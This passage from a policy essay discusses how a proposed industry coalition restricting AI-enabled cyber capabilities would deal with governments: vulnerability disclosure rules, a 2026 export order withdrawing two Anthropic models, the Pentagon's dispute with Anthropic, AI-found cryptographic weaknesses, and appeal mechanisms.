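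Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in companies' decisions. A coalition could give the findings weight by contract. Each member would accept its evaluator for a fixed term of several years, agree in advance which findings would make it forfeit its deposit, and let the trustee see the unredacted report. Anthropic has promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Governments could help most by giving evaluators a legal right to stay when the company wants to remove them.

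## Dealing with governments that want the weapons

A government that can protect an evaluator can also order a company to withdraw a product, hand over information or keep quiet. Governments also buy, build and use cyber weapons, so coalition members would often restrict software that their own governments want.

### Norms that companies proposed to states

Microsoft first tried to persuade governments to restrain themselves. By 2015 it had proposed six norms, or rules of conduct without legal force. Under them, states would:

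- not make technology companies weaken their products or insert back doors
- normally report vulnerabilities to the product's maker instead of stockpiling, buying, selling or exploiting them
- show restraint in developing cyber weapons, and keep any they do develop limited, precise and not reusable
- work against the spread of cyber weapons
- limit their offensive operations so as not to cause damage on a huge scale
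- help companies detect, contain and recover from attacks

The second norm probably asks the most of governments, because a spy agency that reports a flaw loses a way into other people's computers.

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for a "Digital Geneva Convention", a treaty under which states would protect civilians from government cyberattacks in peacetime. He also wanted an independent organization to investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible.

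Within months, two worldwide attacks supported his case. The WannaCry and NotPetya malware spread with the help of an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and also protects American government systems. The policy researcher Tim Maurer (2018), in *Private Companies Take the Lead on Cyber Security*, puts the cost at several billion dollars. (He is not the Maurer who studied industry self-governance.)

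States never negotiated Smith's treaty. They don't even agree that using or acquiring cyber weapons is always wrong, as Lin noted the year before Smith proposed the treaty.

Governments have accepted weaker, non-binding commitments. In 2015 a United Nations group of 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed voluntary norms on reporting vulnerabilities and preventing the spread of malicious tools. A successor group broke up in 2017 without a report because its members disagreed about how international law applies in cyberspace. In 2018 France launched the Paris Call, a non-binding declaration open to states and companies. China, Russia and the United States did not sign at launch, but the United States joined in 2021.

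Some officials asked why Microsoft's norms covered only states. Microsoft added norms for companies in 2016, and critics then asked why no other company was arguing for such norms. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord was partly a response to both complaints, according to Tim Maurer. But its "no offense" pledge protects only "innocent citizens and enterprises", and the accord doesn't say who decides which targets are innocent. A government that attacks someone will usually deny that the target is.

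### Flaws that governments keep secret

American agencies decide case by case whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw they know of. They use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017:

1. An agency that learns of an unknown flaw reports it to a secretariat run by the NSA, and recommends disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies, and those with an interest have five business days to respond.
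3. If they can't agree, a board from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary.
4. The government tells the maker about a flaw the board wants to disclose, within seven business days if possible. The board reconsiders the flaws it keeps every year.

The board weighs a flaw's danger to the product's users against its value for spying, policing and military operations. Companies have no seat on the board. An agency may also be unable to disclose a flaw if it bought the exploit under a contract that forbids disclosure. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, including ten it had considered in earlier years, but it didn't say how many it kept secret. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that "the scales are tilted".

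The WannaCry attack shows the risk of a government keeping a software flaw secret. The NSA had used the exploit behind the attack for years and warned Microsoft only after losing control of it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but many machines still lacked it when WannaCry struck two months later.

If AI has made rediscovery more common, keeping flaws secret is riskier than it was when the government wrote these rules. If outsiders now find a third of secret flaws each year instead of 6 percent, a flaw the board keeps has a one in three chance of being found before its first annual review. Coalition members would raise that chance by searching their own products, and would sometimes unknowingly repair a flaw their government was using.

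Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report any vulnerability in those products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

Late in 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs. Alibaba reported it to the American nonprofit that maintains Log4j, as a coalition would have wanted a member to do. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with the cloud business for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry too.

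A Chinese member, or an American member that sells its products in China, might therefore have to tell the ministry about flaws that the coalition's rules required it to keep confidential. If a repair took two weeks, the ministry would know about the flaw for about 12 days before customers could protect themselves.

### The order that withdrew two models

In June 2026 the US government overrode a company's decisions about who could use its models. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then shut off both models for everyone on June 12.

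Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore couldn't comply just by blocking connections from abroad, and it probably had no quick way to check every customer's citizenship.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the U.S. government did not publish its order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos, so outsiders couldn't assess the reasoning behind it. Anthropic said there might have been a "misunderstanding" about security flaws in Fable 5. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted it to use a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026).

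Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter dated June 30, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. It was unclear why officials had changed their minds, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

If Fable 5 really had a dangerous flaw, the fast order may have prevented harm. But it also took the models away from defenders, including American ones. If a coalition gave defenders in many countries the same model, a similar order could shut down most of its program overnight, and its foreign members might not be allowed to test the model.

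### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

A government can also punish a supplier for limiting what customers may do. Anthropic let American national security agencies use Claude, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to describe the dispute that followed.

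In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

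Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The government argued that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech.

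On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation was still in force then.

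An army has good reason not to depend on software that its supplier might restrict during a war. But a coalition needs its members to be able to restrict customers, which the Pentagon treated as a danger. Coalition contracts could easily lead to the same dispute. For example, a member that promised never to help anyone break into a computer without the owner's permission would be refusing work that spy agencies consider lawful.

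Members would also be less likely to obey the coalition's rules if obeying lost them government business. Suppose a member that obeyed would give up a forbidden sale worth $50 million and lose $300 million in government contracts. If the coalition had a 25 percent chance of detecting a violation, it would need a penalty of at least $1.4 billion to deter one, compared with $200 million if the member would lose only the sale. Few companies would agree to such a penalty. The founders would probably have to make an exception for orders from a member's own government, and other governments would then want the same exception.

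### The weaknesses in encryption

In 2026, AI companies restricted access to dangerous knowledge much as a coalition might, but in doing so they consulted closely with a government that does codebreaking.

The encryption that protects bank logins and private messages relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A powerful quantum computer could solve some of these problems. NIST, the US agency responsible for civilian encryption standards, has therefore adopted "post-quantum" standards based on different problems.

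Anthropic had published some of its models' earlier findings. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) described attacks on a newer signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The companies were also making progress on attacks that might affect such systems. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government about this progress in private discussions that had begun by the summer. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work.

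It is uncertain how much work stopped. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). VandeHei couldn't tell whether every company had complied. On December 8, Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reported that the NSA disputed having asked for a pause. Several news organizations had separately reported a request, so there probably was one, but it may have been less formal or narrower than reported.

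#### The public warning

On December 2 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the three bodies as saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

The same day, in a separate notice, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) says the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in this notice. The two notices may be consistent, since military secrets often have to stay secret for decades, but readers could easily take them as contradictory.

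*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, jointly supported the government's call to move faster. Large companies can evidently agree quickly when the government has already taken a position and none of them has to refuse a customer.

The government didn't name the affected algorithms, so outsiders guessed. Cloudflare's chief executive, who said his company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian feared that panic would lead organizations to rush the change and cause outages. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

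#### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

On December 5 the two companies issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). It says their researchers separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses have always existed, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and don't immediately threaten the public. The companies described these measures:

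- They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.
- They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.
- They are adding safeguards so that neither their commercial nor their internal models help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.
- They are moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, instead of several years from now, with critical systems first.

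The statement includes no penalties, no outside checks, and no promise to stop research. It argues that companies should test their models' code-breaking skills before release, because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

Reuters' sources say the NSA is considering stricter rules that would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit customers' use of commercial models to find weaknesses, and give the agency a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would exclude many foreign researchers, and one source said that some might lose access to their own work. A compulsory first look would also bring American practice closer to China's reporting rule.

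#### The objection to slowing research

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing such discoveries, particularly when people need time to protect their systems, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people can trust an encryption system only after experts have repeatedly tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. A pause would therefore leave adversaries free to make the same discoveries while defenders learned less.

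Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but this doesn't weaken her argument. The joint statement partly supports her second point, since two companies separately found weaknesses within months, although they didn't say whether they had found the same ones. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Other experts and large technology companies also said that controls on research would harm national security, according to Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*.

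But the case for a pause is reasonable. Some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, and a pause would keep the companies from making discoveries that could be stolen. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work and who sees the results.

The time a pause could gain seems short. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures applied to code-breaking, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. Even a full 90 days from the joint statement would end in early March 2027, almost four months before the companies' deadline for changing their systems. Many other organizations will take longer. Changing systems also can't protect encrypted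 messages that someone has already copied and stored.

More research could at least show which systems people need to replace first. But the public would benefit only if somebody told them the results, and the NSA has mixed motives because it can use the same weaknesses for spying. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, but nobody can answer that without access to classified information. He thinks NIST should speak for the government rather than the NSA, and that officials should brief cryptographers and let them talk publicly.

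### Legitimacy and appeal

No legislature or treaty has authorized a few mostly American companies to decide which security tools everyone else may have. In the dressmakers' case, Justice Black objected that private companies had taken over a power that belonged to Congress. People outside the United States can also object that they have no vote for Congress.

Foreign governments might also see the coalition as an arm of the US government. Anthropic already works with American officials to review applicants for its least restricted cyber models. VandeHei compares the NSA's hidden scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of the models. A French or Brazilian official could reasonably suspect that American agencies would keep their own access whatever the coalition decided for everyone else.

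The appeals available depend on who loses access and where they are.

| Who loses access | Where they can appeal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher whose exploit a code host deletes | The host; in the European Union, often an independent body too | The body can't force the host to restore the exploit |
| Tester whom an AI company refuses | Usually only the company | There is no general right to be a customer |
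| Seller whose product several members refuse | Competition authorities or courts | A case may take years |
| Foreign company that loses a member's service | Its own country's courts, if the member does business there | A court may have little power over staff and servers abroad |
| Foreign government | Diplomacy, or action against the member's local business | The member may be obeying its own government |

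The European rights come from the Digital Services Act, which requires hosting companies to give reasons when they remove something and all but the smallest platforms to handle complaints. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech limits the government, but it doesn't usually require a private company to host anyone's code.

A large foreign company may be able to get a decision reversed quickly. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. An independent researcher would rarely have the money or influence to do the same.

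Defenders of private control can reply that companies don't need a public mandate to choose their customers. A shopkeeper may refuse to sell a knife to someone who has just threatened a neighbor. This argument is weaker if every shop in the country keeps the same list of banned customers.

Technology companies can also argue that governments are worse judges because governments want to use the weapons. The companies have customers in many countries and a commercial reason to protect all of them. Tim Maurer notes that the Tech Accord focuses on protecting users whatever their location or citizenship. He also thinks stated norms are useful even when broken, because others can measure behavior against them, as with the ban on chemical weapons.

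These are good reasons to let companies refuse to help with attacks, but they don't justify letting companies decide appeals against their own decisions. Since 2020, Meta has let an outside Oversight Board review some of its decisions about posts on its social networks, and it has agreed to carry out the board's rulings on individual posts. But Meta pays for the board through a trust and isn't bound by its broader recommendations.

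A coalition could set up a similar panel, with members from several regions and no majority from any one country. The panel would need the power to restore a researcher's access and a way to rule within hours in emergencies. It should publish its reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers. Companies in the coalition could also promise to tell the panel when a government asked them to refuse a customer or make an exception. Secrecy orders would sometimes forbid this, so the panel might never hear about the requests that most needed independent review.
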